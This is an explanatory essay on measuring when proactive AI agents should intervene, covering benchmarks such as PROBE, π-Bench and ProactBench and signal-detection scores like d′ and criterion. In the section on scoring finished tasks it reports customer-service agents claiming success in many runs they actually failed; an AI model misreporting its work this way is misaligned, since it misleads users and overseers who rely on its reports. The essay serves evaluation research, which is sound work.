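# How to measure whether AI agents act at the right moment without being asked

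## What acting unprompted means and how it goes wrong

A proactive AI agent is a software assistant, usually a large language model connected to other programs, that acts without being asked. It watches some part of a person's life, such as their mail, their screen or a conversation, and at each moment either acts or stays quiet. Most assistants instead wait for a person to type a request. Researchers commonly test those assistants by giving them a complete instruction and checking the result. Such a test doesn't measure whether a proactive agent can tell when to start. An agent may write excellent invoices and still be a nuisance because it offers to write one whenever its owner opens a spreadsheet, or useless because it never notices that an invoice is missing.

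These agents are now consumer products. In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent, in the United States. Meta (2026) says Muse remembers enough about a person to "make suggestions unprompted". Later that month OpenAI announced Dots, agents that keep watching a person's connected apps after the chat window closes. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a Dot notices that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries, with prices. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers and began the rollout in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

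### What counts as unprompted

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of research on such systems, define a proactive action relative to an instruction. They start from whatever the person has already specified, either in a current request or in an automation rule set up beforehand. That specification may settle everything, state only a vague aim, or be empty. Anything the agent then does, other than stay silent, is proactive if it meets four conditions:

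1. The agent introduced something that the specification did not entail. This could be an opportunity to help, a time to start, a subgoal, a search for information or a commitment to do something in the outside world.
2. The agent had a real alternative, such as staying silent or simply completing the task as given.
3. The agent chose the action from its beliefs about what the person wants, about the surroundings and about the consequences.
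4. The agent's objective includes a benefit that the person endorses, or a benefit to a task they share.

The first condition depends on whether the agent had a decision to make, not on who speaks first. A timer goes off unprompted, but it fails this condition because the user set the time in advance and left it nothing to decide. Suppose someone asks an agent to book a table for Friday without saying for how many people. The agent could guess or ask. If it weighs those options and asks, the question can count as proactive even though a request was pending, because the request left open whether to ask. The same question would not count if the agent's operator required it to confirm every booking. Tang and colleagues exclude compulsory escalation for this reason. An agent that must alert a supervisor whenever a payment exceeds some limit cannot choose to stay silent, so testing whether it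 raises the alert measures only whether it follows rules.

Initiative is also different from autonomy and skill. An agent that spends six hours on an assigned programming job is still reactive, even if it plans each step without supervision and chooses its own wording and search path. An agent that only points out a clash between two meetings, without being asked, shows initiative but very little autonomy. Initiative doesn't require long-term memory either. An agent can warn of an immediate hazard without remembering anything about the person, while one that searches years of records only when told to is reactive.

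Only some of the behaviour that companies advertise as "proactive" meets this definition. Meta promises that Muse will come back to a person when it needs approval, for instance before it sends an email or makes a purchase. That check doesn't count if a fixed rule requires it. Muse also comes back "when something changes", which is harder to classify. If the person asked to hear about any change in the price of a car, their instruction already determines when Muse should speak. But if they only said that they wanted to sell the car for more, Muse has to judge which changes deserve an interruption, and that judgment is proactive. In the dinner demonstration, the Dot's suggestion of two meals counts. The later steps, in which the Dot pulls up the order the user picked and waits for approval, mostly follow from the user's choice and the approval requirement. A test of the Dot's timing would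 therefore cover the suggestion and all the earlier moments when the Dot didn't make one.

The third and fourth conditions are hard to test because an agent's beliefs and objectives do not appear in a log of its actions. The fourth would also exclude interruptions made purely to sell people things, which a test should catch. A shorter definition suits measurement better: an unprompted action, or intervention, is anything the agent chooses to do, other than stay silent, that no current request or preset rule required. This definition keeps the substance of the first two conditions and also counts bad interventions.

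### Silent, ask, assist, act

Tang and colleagues sort what an agent can do at any moment into four modes. In silent mode, the agent keeps observing but does nothing visible. In ask mode, it asks the person for their goal, a missing fact, a preference or an authorisation. In assist mode, it offers information, a suggestion or a draft that the person can reject. In act mode, it uses tools, commits resources or changes something in the outside world.

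*Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes one of OpenAI's examples for Dots, which includes most of these. An early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. His Dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. Preparing the draft was assistance, and seeking approval was asking. Sending the invoice was an act, but it was no longer unprompted because the tester had approved it. A bolder agent would have sent the invoice and told him afterwards.

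Whether it is least intrusive for an agent to ask, assist or act depends on the case. Tang and colleagues reject the idea that each is more intrusive than the one before, and they seem right to. A question takes attention and may come at a bad time, so it can be more annoying than a small act that the person can easily undo. A suggestion leaves the decision with the person but can steer it, and people may come to rely too heavily on suggestions. Acting saves the most effort but raises problems of permission and of reversing mistakes.

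Unlike acting, staying silent keeps an agent's other options open. An agent that doesn't mention an invoice at nine o'clock can still raise it at ten, when it may know more. Tang and colleagues include the value of being able to step in later in the value of staying silent. A tester therefore can't call a single silent moment a mistake without some idea of how long the chance to help would have lasted.

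Background reading is a borderline case between acting and staying silent. Keverenge reports that, according to OpenAI, Dots use read-only tools for proactive background research, so they can look through connected apps but cannot change anything in them. Searching for information can make an action proactive under the first condition above, and reading someone's mail reduces their privacy even if nobody notices. But the person sees nothing happen, so when counting interruptions, the simplest course is to treat reading as part of watching, and therefore as silence, and to deal with privacy separately.

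### Four outcomes

Testers have to divide the stream of events into decision opportunities, which are moments when the agent could intervene or stay silent and the test records which it did. They can cut the stream into equal slices of time, or place an opportunity at each event, such as the arrival of an email, or at each stage of a task. Finer slices produce many more moments when nothing is going on, which give the same agent many more chances to be correctly silent. Tang and colleagues therefore want studies to state how they construct their opportunities and to fix the complete stream beforehand. A test that includes only moments when the agent should help cannot detect an agent that helps too often.

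The tester also needs a reference label for each opportunity, saying whether there was a need, that is, a state of affairs in which an intervention would be warranted. The label may come from the user, an expert, a simulated user or another language model, and these sources need not agree. With the labels in place there are four possible outcomes:

- a hit, when the agent intervenes and there was a need;
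- a missed intervention, or miss, when it stays silent and there was a need;
- a spurious intervention, or false alarm, when it intervenes and there was no need;
- a correct silence, when it stays silent and there was no need.

Consider an invented agent that watches one person's mail and calendar for 10 hours. The tester divides the time into 1,000 decision opportunities, one every 36 seconds, and labels 20 of them as needs. One might be an unanswered email from a client with a deadline that afternoon, another a pair of meetings in the same hour. At the other 980 opportunities there is nothing that warrants an intervention. To keep the example simple, each need falls at exactly one opportunity. The agent does as follows:

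| | Need | No need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent intervenes | 16 hits | 49 false alarms | 65 |
| Agent stays silent | 4 misses | 931 correct silences | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The agent caught most of what mattered, but it also interrupted its owner 49 times in a working day for no good reason, so the table doesn't make it obvious whether the agent is good.

In ordinary use, nobody would see the whole table. The person sees only the 65 interventions and can accept, reject or ignore each one. The 4 misses look the same as the 931 correct silences, because nothing happens in either case. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback. The system can record when someone rejects a poor suggestion, but when it stays silent, it cannot observe whether the person needed help. They point out that an agent that learns only from visible acceptance will drift towards moments when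 people readily say yes, and may overlook people it could have helped. Reviewers face the same limit. Ortiz, who had been sceptical of agents, set up a Dot, entered nothing further and began to receive notifications, some of them impressive. That is decent evidence that Dots produce hits, but it doesn't show how many needs the Dot missed, because a reviewer can only assess the notifications that arrive.

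### Errors that the four outcomes leave out

An intervention can answer a real need and still come too early or too late. Each need has an acceptable window, the span of time in which an intervention would be welcome and useful. Suppose a client emails at 10:00 asking for a signed contract by noon. The recipient is in a meeting until 10:30 and needs half an hour to find and sign the document, so the window for a reminder runs from about 10:30 to 11:30. A reminder at 10:05 would interrupt the meeting, and one at 11:50 would leave too little time.

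Tang and colleagues propose to pair an intervention with a need only when it falls inside that need's window, and to use each intervention and each need at most once. This rule is sensible, but it counts one late reminder as two errors. The reminder at 11:50 pairs with nothing, so it counts as a false alarm, and the contract counts as a miss because no reminder came in time. An agent that had said nothing about the contract would have made only one error, even though the late reminder may have done some good, if it prompted the person to ring the client and ask for another hour. Similarly, three alerts about the contract, all inside the window, count as one hit and two unmatched interventions.

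For interventions that land in the window, Tang and colleagues recommend reporting a signed error, the time of the intervention minus the ideal time. A negative number means early and a positive one means late. The sign matters because acting early and acting late need opposite fixes. Testers should also look at the spread of errors and not just the average, because an agent that is ten minutes early half the time and ten minutes late the other half has an average error of zero.

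An agent can also act at the right moment but do too much or too little. After the client's email arrives, it might reply on its own and promise the contract by eleven, when the person would have wanted to review a draft first. Or it might offer to help with the inbox, when the person needed the contract open and ready to sign. Both count as hits in the table above, so any of the 16 hits there could be such an error. To catch these errors, a tester needs to label the appropriate mode at each opportunity as well as the need, and can then tabulate the agent's chosen mode against the labeled mode.

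Doing too little is the harder of these errors to judge. Tang and colleagues recommend that an agent assist or ask rather than act when its confidence is low or the risk is high. An agent that follows this advice will sometimes ask a question that seems too cautious to a labeller who knows what happened later. But asking may have been the best choice given what the agent could see at the time.

### Five views of what to score

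People who agree on every entry in such a record can still disagree about what to score, and there are five main views. Some would score finished tasks, so an agent does well if it finds the right piece of work and completes it correctly. Others would score detection, meaning how well the agent tells moments of need from all other moments, whatever the quality of its help. A third group would weight each kind of error by the harm it does, because a needless notification and a missed deadline do not harm a person equally. A fourth would credit an intervention only for what it changed, which means comparing what happened with what would have happened had the agent made the opposite choice. A fifth would fail any action that the person had not authorised, however timely or useful it was.

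## The case for scoring finished tasks

The case for scoring finished tasks is that people use an assistant to get things done. Someone whose agent watches their mail wants the invoice sent and the contract signed, and cares about the agent's timing only where it affects those results. On this view, a tester should put the agent in a situation where something needs doing, let it run, and check whether it did the right thing properly.

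One advantage of scoring finished tasks is that the tester doesn't have to rely on the agent's own report. Suppose the task is to buy two units of some product. A short script can look up the order and confirm the product and quantity, so an agent that claims a purchase it didn't make fails. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that in some domains of tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the agent claimed success in 45–48% of the runs it failed, though in the telecom domain the figure was only 3%. Language models that read the transcripts to detect these false claims scored no higher than 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

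Scores are also comparable, because every agent faces the same tasks and the same grader. For *UniClawBench*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) wrote 400 tasks in English and Chinese for what they call proactive agents. In one, the agent reads a PDF, creates a record in a citation manager, writes a note on the paper in another program and saves screenshots as proof. A hidden supervisor model grades each run against step-by-step checkpoints. Another model plays the user and can send up to two rounds of feedback, but it can't see the grading criteria. Of ten models, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate, 47.5%. The supervisor's verdicts matched the majority of three human experts on 92% of 50 sampled runs. Because the tasks stay constant, Chen and colleagues could also separate the effect of the model from that of the software around it. GPT-5.4 passed 40.7% of tasks in one agent framework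 and 29.0% in a lighter one.

Defenders of this approach can add that a harmful intervention should show up as a worse result, since an agent that emails the wrong client or moves a meeting that was fine leaves behind a wrong email or calendar. *VibeLifeBench* (2026) has 200 tasks that each simulate weeks of someone's life, such as a trip to Japan with elderly parents, and 12,261 checks on the bookings, messages and files that the agent leaves. An agent that breaks the trip's budget or leaks personal information loses far more credit than one that makes a cosmetic slip. An agent also loses credit for missing an intervention that a check depends on. The best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, scored 32.5 out of 100.

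Finally, scoring finished tasks seems to avoid a difficult argument about what the right moment was. If reminders at 10:40 and 11:10 would each get the contract signed by noon, the tester can treat them as equally good.

### Tasks that nobody states

Each UniClawBench task starts with an instruction describing the work, so finishing it is mostly evidence of skill. Other researchers also score results but leave out some or all of the instruction.

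Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reactivity*, went furthest. Their benchmark, PROBE, contains 1,000 synthetic workplace cases. For each case they took a persona from a LinkedIn profile and had a language model invent the person's colleagues, priorities and about 80 emails, calendar entries and documents, which come to roughly 108,000 tokens (word fragments) of text. A few of the documents together reveal one "bottleneck". In one case, a supplier has delivered data in the wrong file format for a report due at a meeting on Monday, and the IT ticket to convert the file has gone three days without a reply. The agent has to return three things:

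- the documents that reveal the problem;
- a description of the problem;
- one action from a list of about 25, with details such as the recipient and the deadline filled in.

Only one action on the list resolves the problem. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest on this last step, at 0.40, which Pasternak and colleagues report as 40% end-to-end success. That is slightly generous, because an action with most but not all of its critical details earned half a point, so either model may have fully solved fewer than 40% of the cases. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may well do better. Three human annotators also found the cases nontrivial, averaging 0.71 for describing the problem and 0.67 for the action, even though they worked from summaries of about 1,000 tokens with the irrelevant documents removed.

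The separate scores for each step are the best argument for evaluating an agent all the way through to its actions. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 both scored 0.42 for describing the bottleneck, but GPT-4.1-mini scored only 0.20 for its actions. A test that stopped at noticing the problem would rate the two models as equals, even though GPT-4.1-mini is worse at acting on it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *π-Bench*, hide requirements instead of whole problems. They simulate five users (a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier) and give each one 20 sessions of work in a shared set of files, for 100 tasks in all. A session usually opens with a short, vague request. Behind it are "hidden intents", 524 across the benchmark, which are things the user wants but hasn't said, such as a file-naming convention from an earlier session. After each of the agent's turns, the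 model playing the user checks whether the agent has met a hidden intent unasked, or has asked a specific question about one. If the agent has done neither, the simulated user reveals an intent and the work continues. This gives two scores:

- proactivity = (intents the agent met unasked + intents it asked about) ÷ all hidden intents
- completeness = checklist items satisfied ÷ all checklist items

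Suppose a task has five hidden intents. If the agent meets two, asks about one and waits to be told the other two, its proactivity is 60%, no matter how good the final document is. Of nine models, GPT-5.4 had the highest average proactivity, at 67.0%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completeness, at 67.6%.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant addresses what the user implied but didn't say, even when there may be no task left to finish. Its 198 dialogues contain 624 "trigger points", turns at which a good reply would do this. For example, a user who has been preparing an installation signs off by saying that they will load the car after work tomorrow. One reply wishes them a safe drive. A better one suggests packing in reverse order of installation, so that whatever is installed first comes out first. A planner model writes the grading criteria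 for each trigger before the assistant replies, and the assistant sees only the conversation. Early triggers ("Emergent") depend on a single detail, and later ones ("Critical") require combining several. "Recovery" triggers, like the one about the car, come after the user has signalled that the job is done.

All 16 models that Harfi and colleagues tested found Recovery triggers hard. GPT-5.5 did best, passing 37.2%, and 14 of the 16 passed fewer than 20%. Recovery scores were also hard to predict from other tests. The models' scores on six standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following correlate with one another at 0.83 on average. Emergent and Critical scores fit the same pattern, but Recovery's average correlation with the six is only 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.71). For example, Kimi K2.6 beats GPT-5.5 by 4.6 points on one of the coding benchmarks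 but passes only 7.4% of Recovery triggers.

The 0.51 correlation should be treated cautiously because it comes from only sixteen models, and most of them score near the bottom, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The scores also depend on the grader. GPT-5.5 led the next model on Recovery by 25.5 points when GPT-5.4 did the grading. On a subsample of the dialogues, it still led, but by 8.2 points with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6. The safer conclusion is that a model's results on assigned work are a poor guide to what it will do without being asked, so measuring initiative requires a separate test.

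### How timing errors drop out of the score

None of these four benchmarks tests the decision to start, because each one sets the starting moment in advance. In UniClawBench the user's instruction sets it, and in π-Bench the user's request usually does. In ProactBench the agent replies at a turn the planner has already picked. PROBE gives the agent a fixed set of documents and tells it to find the bottleneck now. It therefore gives the same score to an agent that would have spotted the wrong file format on Thursday, with time to fix it, and one that would have spotted it on Sunday night.

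Every PROBE test case also contains a problem to find. Prevalence is therefore 100%, and two of the four outcomes, false alarms and correct silences, cannot occur. The agent must always name a bottleneck and an action, so it can lose points for choosing the wrong action but not for a tendency to see emergencies everywhere. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) describes PROBE as scoring false interruptions, but PROBE's three measures cover only the documents, the description and the action. Pasternak and colleagues themselves list "figuring out when to act" among the problems that remain unsolved.

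ProactBench has a similar gap. All 624 of its triggers are moments that call for a contribution, and it doesn't score the turns in between, so a model could add an unrequested tip to every reply without losing points for the extra ones. Harfi and colleagues have evidence that people like the tips. They showed raters pairs of replies from the same model, one written with access to the Recovery grading criteria and one without, and raters preferred the first in 80% of the 144 comparisons that weren't ties. But all of those comparisons come from moments chosen because a tip would fit, so they don't show how people would react to a tip on every turn. Harfi and colleagues write that the aim is to learn when initiative is welcome, not to maximise it.

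π-Bench has the same problem, because an agent can raise its score by asking too many questions. A vague "anything else?" gets no credit, which is a sensible safeguard, but the proactivity formula has no deduction for specific questions that match no hidden intent. In the earlier task with five hidden intents, an agent that asks three questions and gets three matches scores 60%, while one that asks 20 and gets four matches scores 80%. Zhang and colleagues also report how many turns each model needs, as a rough measure of the burden on the user. That wouldn't catch the second agent, which could put all 20 questions in one message and finish in fewer turns.

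We can see the loss by comparing the agent in the previous section's invented working day, which had 16 hits and 49 false alarms, with a second agent that has 16 hits and 196 false alarms. We assume that both do good work whenever they respond to a real need.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Needs handled, of 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Task success rate | 80% | 80% |
| False alarms, of 980 quiet opportunities | 49 (5%) | 196 (20%) |
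| Average gap between false alarms | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Interventions that answered a need | 16 of 65 (25%) | 16 of 212 (8%) |

To turn this day into a task benchmark, a tester would make each of the 20 moments of need a separate case and leave out the rest. Both agents would score 80%, even though most people would soon switch the second one off. The tester could not calculate the lower three rows of the table from the results, because without the 980 quiet opportunities there would be no false alarms to count and no total to divide them by.

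Even when there is a need to act, agents can reach a good final state in very different ways. In the earlier example, a client wants a signed contract by noon. One agent gives the owner a single reminder at 10:40. Another sends five, starting in the middle of the owner's meeting. A third says nothing until the owner remembers at 11:15 and tells it to find the document, which it does. The contract arrives on time in all three cases, so all three agents get full marks when scored by a check of the outbox at noon.

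π-Bench's results suggest that the third pattern is common. On legal tasks that involve handing a matter to someone else, the models averaged 84.1% for completeness and 38.1% for proactivity. They could usually draft the document but left the user to bring up missing materials and follow-up actions. Kimi K2.5 scored 61.6% for completeness, 4 points behind GPT-5.4, but 43.1% for proactivity, 24 points behind. When Zhang and colleagues removed the earlier sessions that a task depended on, three models lost an average of 9.5 points on proactivity and 2.5 on completeness. Completeness suffers less because the simulated user eventually supplies every requirement the agent overlooked. A real person might not think to mention the missing materials, so the same passivity could do more damage in practice than the completeness scores indicate.

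Harmful interventions show up as worse results when they affect something the tester inspects, such as a bank balance, a booking or a file. They don't show up when they only waste the user's attention, because 196 needless interruptions leave the calendar unchanged.

### Adding quiet cases

A defender can reply that these are faults in particular benchmarks, and that designers could add cases where nothing needs doing and deduct points for interrupting, as some already have. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes 64 tasks on a simulated Android phone in which the agent receives no instruction. The agent sees the time, the place, the state of the phone and a log of the user's past behaviour, and the right response may be to act, to ask or to do nothing. The benchmark runs each situation for four users. The agent should perhaps order coffee when one user arrives at the office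 in the morning, but leave the phone alone when another does. *VibeLifeBench* also treats silence as correct when nothing needs handling, and *Omni-Life* (2026), a test of assistants that watch live video, counts unwanted responses per minute of quiet time.

The reply works, but it gives up much of the original position. Once silence can be the right answer, someone has to label the moments when it is right, so people have to settle the question of the right moment, which scoring finished tasks seemed to avoid. The success rate also depends on how many quiet cases the designer includes. Suppose a benchmark pairs the 20 needs from the invented day with 20 typical quiet moments, and counts both handled needs and correct silences as successes. The first agent scores 87.5%, the second 80%, and an agent that never acts 50%. On the full day of 1,000 opportunities, the agent that never acts scores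 highest, at 98%, while the first agent scores 94.7% and the second still 80%.

Deducting points for each interruption requires deciding how many to deduct, and the finished tasks give no basis for that choice. If the deduction for a false alarm is a hundredth of a finished task, the second agent's day is worth about 14 tasks, which is nearly as good as 16 with no interruptions. If it is a tenth of a task, the day is worth less than zero, and the owner would be better off without the agent.

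A single success rate also combines errors that need opposite fixes. On KnowU-Bench, 80% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on the proactive tasks came from intervening when it shouldn't have or staying passive when it should have acted. A developer who saw only the success rate wouldn't know whether to make the agent act more or less often. They would need separate rates for misses, as a share of the cases that called for action, and false alarms, as a share of the cases that didn't. When the agent correctly chose to act, they would also need to check the finished work.

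## The case for scoring detection

A test already measures detection if it includes quiet moments and reports misses and false alarms separately. Some researchers would make detection the main score. In their view, an agent watching a mailbox is like a radiologist looking for tumours. Most of what arrives is noise, with an occasional signal, and the evidence is rarely conclusive. The agent must first tell signal from noise, and a separate test can measure the quality of its help.

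Signal detection theory already provides the mathematics for scoring detection. Statisticians and psychologists developed it in the early 1950s, and *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes how it has since spread to medicine, neuroscience and machine learning. It is useful for testing agents mainly because it measures how well an agent can tell when it is needed separately from how ready it is to act, whereas a success rate combines the two.

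### Evidence and criterion

The theory assumes that at each decision opportunity, the agent has stronger or weaker evidence of a need. A client's email with "by noon" in the subject line is strong evidence, and a newsletter is weak evidence. But some newsletters mention deadlines, and some clients include an urgent request in the middle of a friendly note. A graph of how often each strength of evidence occurs would therefore show two overlapping bell curves, one for quiet moments and one, further to the right, for moments of need.

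The agent intervenes whenever the evidence exceeds some level, called its criterion. Because the curves overlap, every criterion produces some errors. Lowering it catches more needs but also causes more false alarms.

A tester can't see the curves but can count two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of needs at which the agent intervened. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of quiet moments at which it intervened. The function z then converts each rate into a distance in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. If the two bell curves have the same width, two formulas recover the picture:

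- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the curves. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the agent is guessing. The value c is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the agent requires more evidence than the midpoint before it acts, and a negative c means it requires less.

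The agent in the invented working day caught 16 of 20 needs and raised 49 false alarms across 980 quiet moments. So H = 0.80 and F = 0.05, which gives d′ = 0.842 + 1.645 ≈ 2.49 and c ≈ 0.40. By these measures the agent discriminates well and is slightly cautious. It still interrupts its owner 49 times a day without need because quiet moments far outnumber needs, as the arithmetic below shows.

### Too ready to act, or unable to tell

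The second agent in the previous section also caught 16 needs but raised 196 false alarms. Suppose a third agent raises the same number of false alarms but catches 19 needs.

| | Cautious agent | Eager agent | Undiscerning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits, of 20 needs | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| False alarms, of 980 quiet moments | 49 | 196 | 196 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.49 | 2.49 | 1.68 |
| Criterion, c | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.00 |

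The owner of the eager agent can easily fix it by raising the threshold of evidence it needs to act. Once the threshold is high enough that the agent raises only 49 false alarms, it will catch 16 needs, the same number as the cautious agent. The same adjustment would leave the undiscerning agent catching about 10. It needs better information or a better model, which a new threshold can't provide.

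Balanced accuracy, the mean of H and 1 − F, hides the difference between the cautious and the eager agent, since both score 87.5%. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real pair like this on When2Call, a benchmark that tests models on when to call a software tool. Two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. Balanced accuracy doesn't show that Gemma should call the tool more often and Phi less often.

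Dong and colleagues also tested whether the remedies really are different. They wrote 1,880 questions about whether to use some tool in some situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. Then they changed open models in two ways:

- They steered a model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations as it ran. This mostly moved the criterion. Steering one version of Mistral-Small-24B raised its rate of tool calls on When2Call from 37% to 55% and moved c from 0.39 to −0.13, while accuracy fell by about three points.
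- They trained models on the correct answers. This raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points on new questions of the same kind, and sensitivity rose on all four models. But the improvement in sensitivity didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

Readiness to act therefore seems easy to adjust and discrimination hard to improve, though the adjustment still has to go in the right direction. Dong and colleagues steered five models towards acting and tested them on five benchmarks. Balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark, but in only one when they chose the direction and strength of steering using 50 labelled examples from each benchmark.

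The same analysis can show what changed between two versions of a model. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents know when to hold back from a task. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, d′ rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, but the newer model was clearly more inclined to act. GPT-5.5 was also more inclined to act than GPT-5.4, but its d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78. A developer who looked only at how often each model went ahead would see the same trend at both companies and miss that only GPT-5.5 had become noticeably better at telling when to act and when to hold back.

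All of this evidence comes from models that were given a question or a task. It shows that sensitivity and criterion can vary separately, but not how they behave when an agent watches someone's mail for a day. An agent's measured criterion also depends on the test's quiet cases, where it should stay silent. If these closely resemble cases where help is needed, they will draw more false alarms and the agent will look eager. If nothing happens in them, the same agent will look cautious. Dong and colleagues put all their questions on a common scale of evidence to avoid this problem, but a model's criterion on those questions still didn't predict its criterion on When2Call (the correlation was −0.01). Their sensitivity scores, however, agreed with three of four other benchmarks. It seems safe to compare the criterion, c, between agents on one test, but not to treat it as a fixed trait of an agent.

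### The ROC curve

If a tester moves an agent's criterion from very strict to very lax and plots H against F at each setting, the points trace a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. An agent that guesses falls on the diagonal, where H = F, and a better one produces a curve that bows towards the top left corner. The cautious and eager agents sit at two points on the same curve, and the undiscerning agent is on a lower one.

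The area under the curve measures sensitivity without requiring a choice of criterion. It equals the chance that the agent has more evidence of need at a randomly chosen moment of need than at a randomly chosen quiet moment. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If the bell curves have equal widths, the area is about 0.96 for both the cautious and eager agents and 0.88 for the undiscerning one.

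A log of interventions gives only one point on an ROC curve. Wixted explains that memory researchers get more points by telling people to be stricter or laxer, or by asking how confident they are in each answer. A tester can do the same with an agent by having it rate the likelihood of a need at every opportunity to act, including those where it stays silent, and then applying different thresholds to the ratings.

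The extra points are worth collecting because the formula for d′ depends on the curves having equal widths, and often they don't. *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks* (Swets, 1986) collected ROC curves from laboratory experiments and several practical fields. With both axes converted to z units, the curves became straight lines, as the theory predicts, but their slopes varied. Equal widths would make every slope 1. When the slope isn't 1, d′ changes with the criterion, so two agents with the same underlying ability can get different values.

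### Why rare needs distort the scores

Over the full day, the cautious agent's accuracy is 94.7%, lower than the 98% an agent would score by never acting. Accuracy weights every moment equally, and 98% of the moments are quiet, so an agent scores high mainly by staying silent in those moments. The cautious agent could raise its accuracy to about 98.5% by becoming so strict about when to act that it caught only 7 of the 20 needs.

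*YETI (YET to Intervene) Proactive Interventions by Multimodal AI Agents* (Bandyopadhyay, Bahirwani and colleagues, 2025) shows with real data that a system can score high accuracy by never intervening. YETI was an early attempt to decide when an assistant in smart glasses should speak up. Its test recordings show novices doing jobs such as assembling a computer while an expert talks them through it, and the moments when the expert stepped in count as the times when help was needed. YETI uses a small vision model to count the objects in one frame per second, and it decides when to intervene based on changes in that count. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also trained three standard classifiers for comparison. Experts intervened in about 4% of the frames, and all three classifiers learned never to intervene. They missed every intervention but had an accuracy of 95.9%, while the main version of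 YETI found 88% of the interventions and had an accuracy of 84.9%.

Tang and colleagues therefore ask testers to report prevalence first. Every table of results should also include an agent that always stays silent, as the baseline that any useful agent has to beat.

Precision, the share of interventions that answered a need, falls most when needs are rare. The cautious agent intervenes at 80% of needs and only 5% of quiet moments, but its precision is about 25% because quiet moments are far more common. If half of the 1,000 moments had been needs, the same agent would have made 400 hits and 25 false alarms, for a precision of 94%. Its d′ is 2.49 in both cases, so a high d′ or a large area under the curve doesn't guarantee that people will find the agent tolerable. For half of its interventions on the actual day to answer a need, the agent would have to raise its criterion until it caught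 about 12 needs and made about 12 false alarms.

Many researchers combine precision with the hit rate, which they call recall, in a score named F1:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The cautious agent's F1 is 32 ÷ 85, or about 0.38. The formula doesn't count correct silences, so an agent can't raise its score by doing nothing, and one that never acts gets zero. But agents with similar F1 scores can differ greatly in how often they interrupt needlessly. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares video-watching assistants that are given only a general role to guide them. The paper's own system beat another, LiveStar, by just 1.47 points of F1 (on a scale of 100, averaged over episodes). But LiveStar made 7.65 unmatched responses a minute and the paper's system made 0.18, or about 460 needless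 interruptions an hour compared with 11. A third system, Dispider, made even fewer needless interruptions, but its F1 was only 1.09 because it rarely spoke when it should have.

d′ is also unreliable when needs are rare. An agent that never raises a false alarm has F = 0, and z(0) is infinite. The usual correction, which Wixted describes, is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5 ÷ N, where N is the number of needs for the hit rate and the number of quiet moments for the false-alarm rate. This works acceptably for a very good agent. For the always-silent agent, it gives a hit rate of 0.5 ÷ 20 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 ÷ 980, so d′ is about 1.3. The agent appears to have some ability to tell needs from quiet moments only because there were more quiet moments than needs. Testers should not compute d′ for an agent that hardly ever acts.

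Testing on equal numbers of needs and quiet moments, as When2Call studies often do, avoids these problems but may change the behavior being measured. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes how people who screen medical images and baggage X-rays change their criterion for reporting a target when targets become more common. If agents also respond to how often needs have come up, a balanced test would measure a readiness to act that they don't have on an ordinary day.

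### An open stream has no natural trials

In a memory experiment each face is a trial, so we know how many chances a person had to give a false alarm. A day of email and meetings doesn't come divided into trials, so the tester has to divide it. The tester chose 36-second slices for the invented day, but could just as easily have chosen another length. The next table keeps the cautious agent's behaviour fixed and changes only the slice length, assuming that each need still occupies one slice and that each false alarm falls in a separate quiet slice.

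| Length of slice | Quiet slices | F | d′ | c | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 180 | 27% | 1.45 | −0.12 | 4.9 |
| 36 seconds | 980 | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 | 4.9 |
| 6 seconds | 5,980 | 0.8% | 3.24 | 0.78 | 4.9 |
| 1 second | 35,980 | 0.14% | 3.84 | 1.08 | 4.9 |

The same 49 interruptions can make the agent look mediocre and slightly eager or superb and very cautious, depending on which time steps the benchmark counts. Some benchmarks nevertheless report rates based on these counts. *ProEvent* (2026), for example, divides the number of time steps with a needless action by the number of steps that required none. This rate is fine for comparing agents on one benchmark but is of little use for comparing results across benchmarks with different steps.

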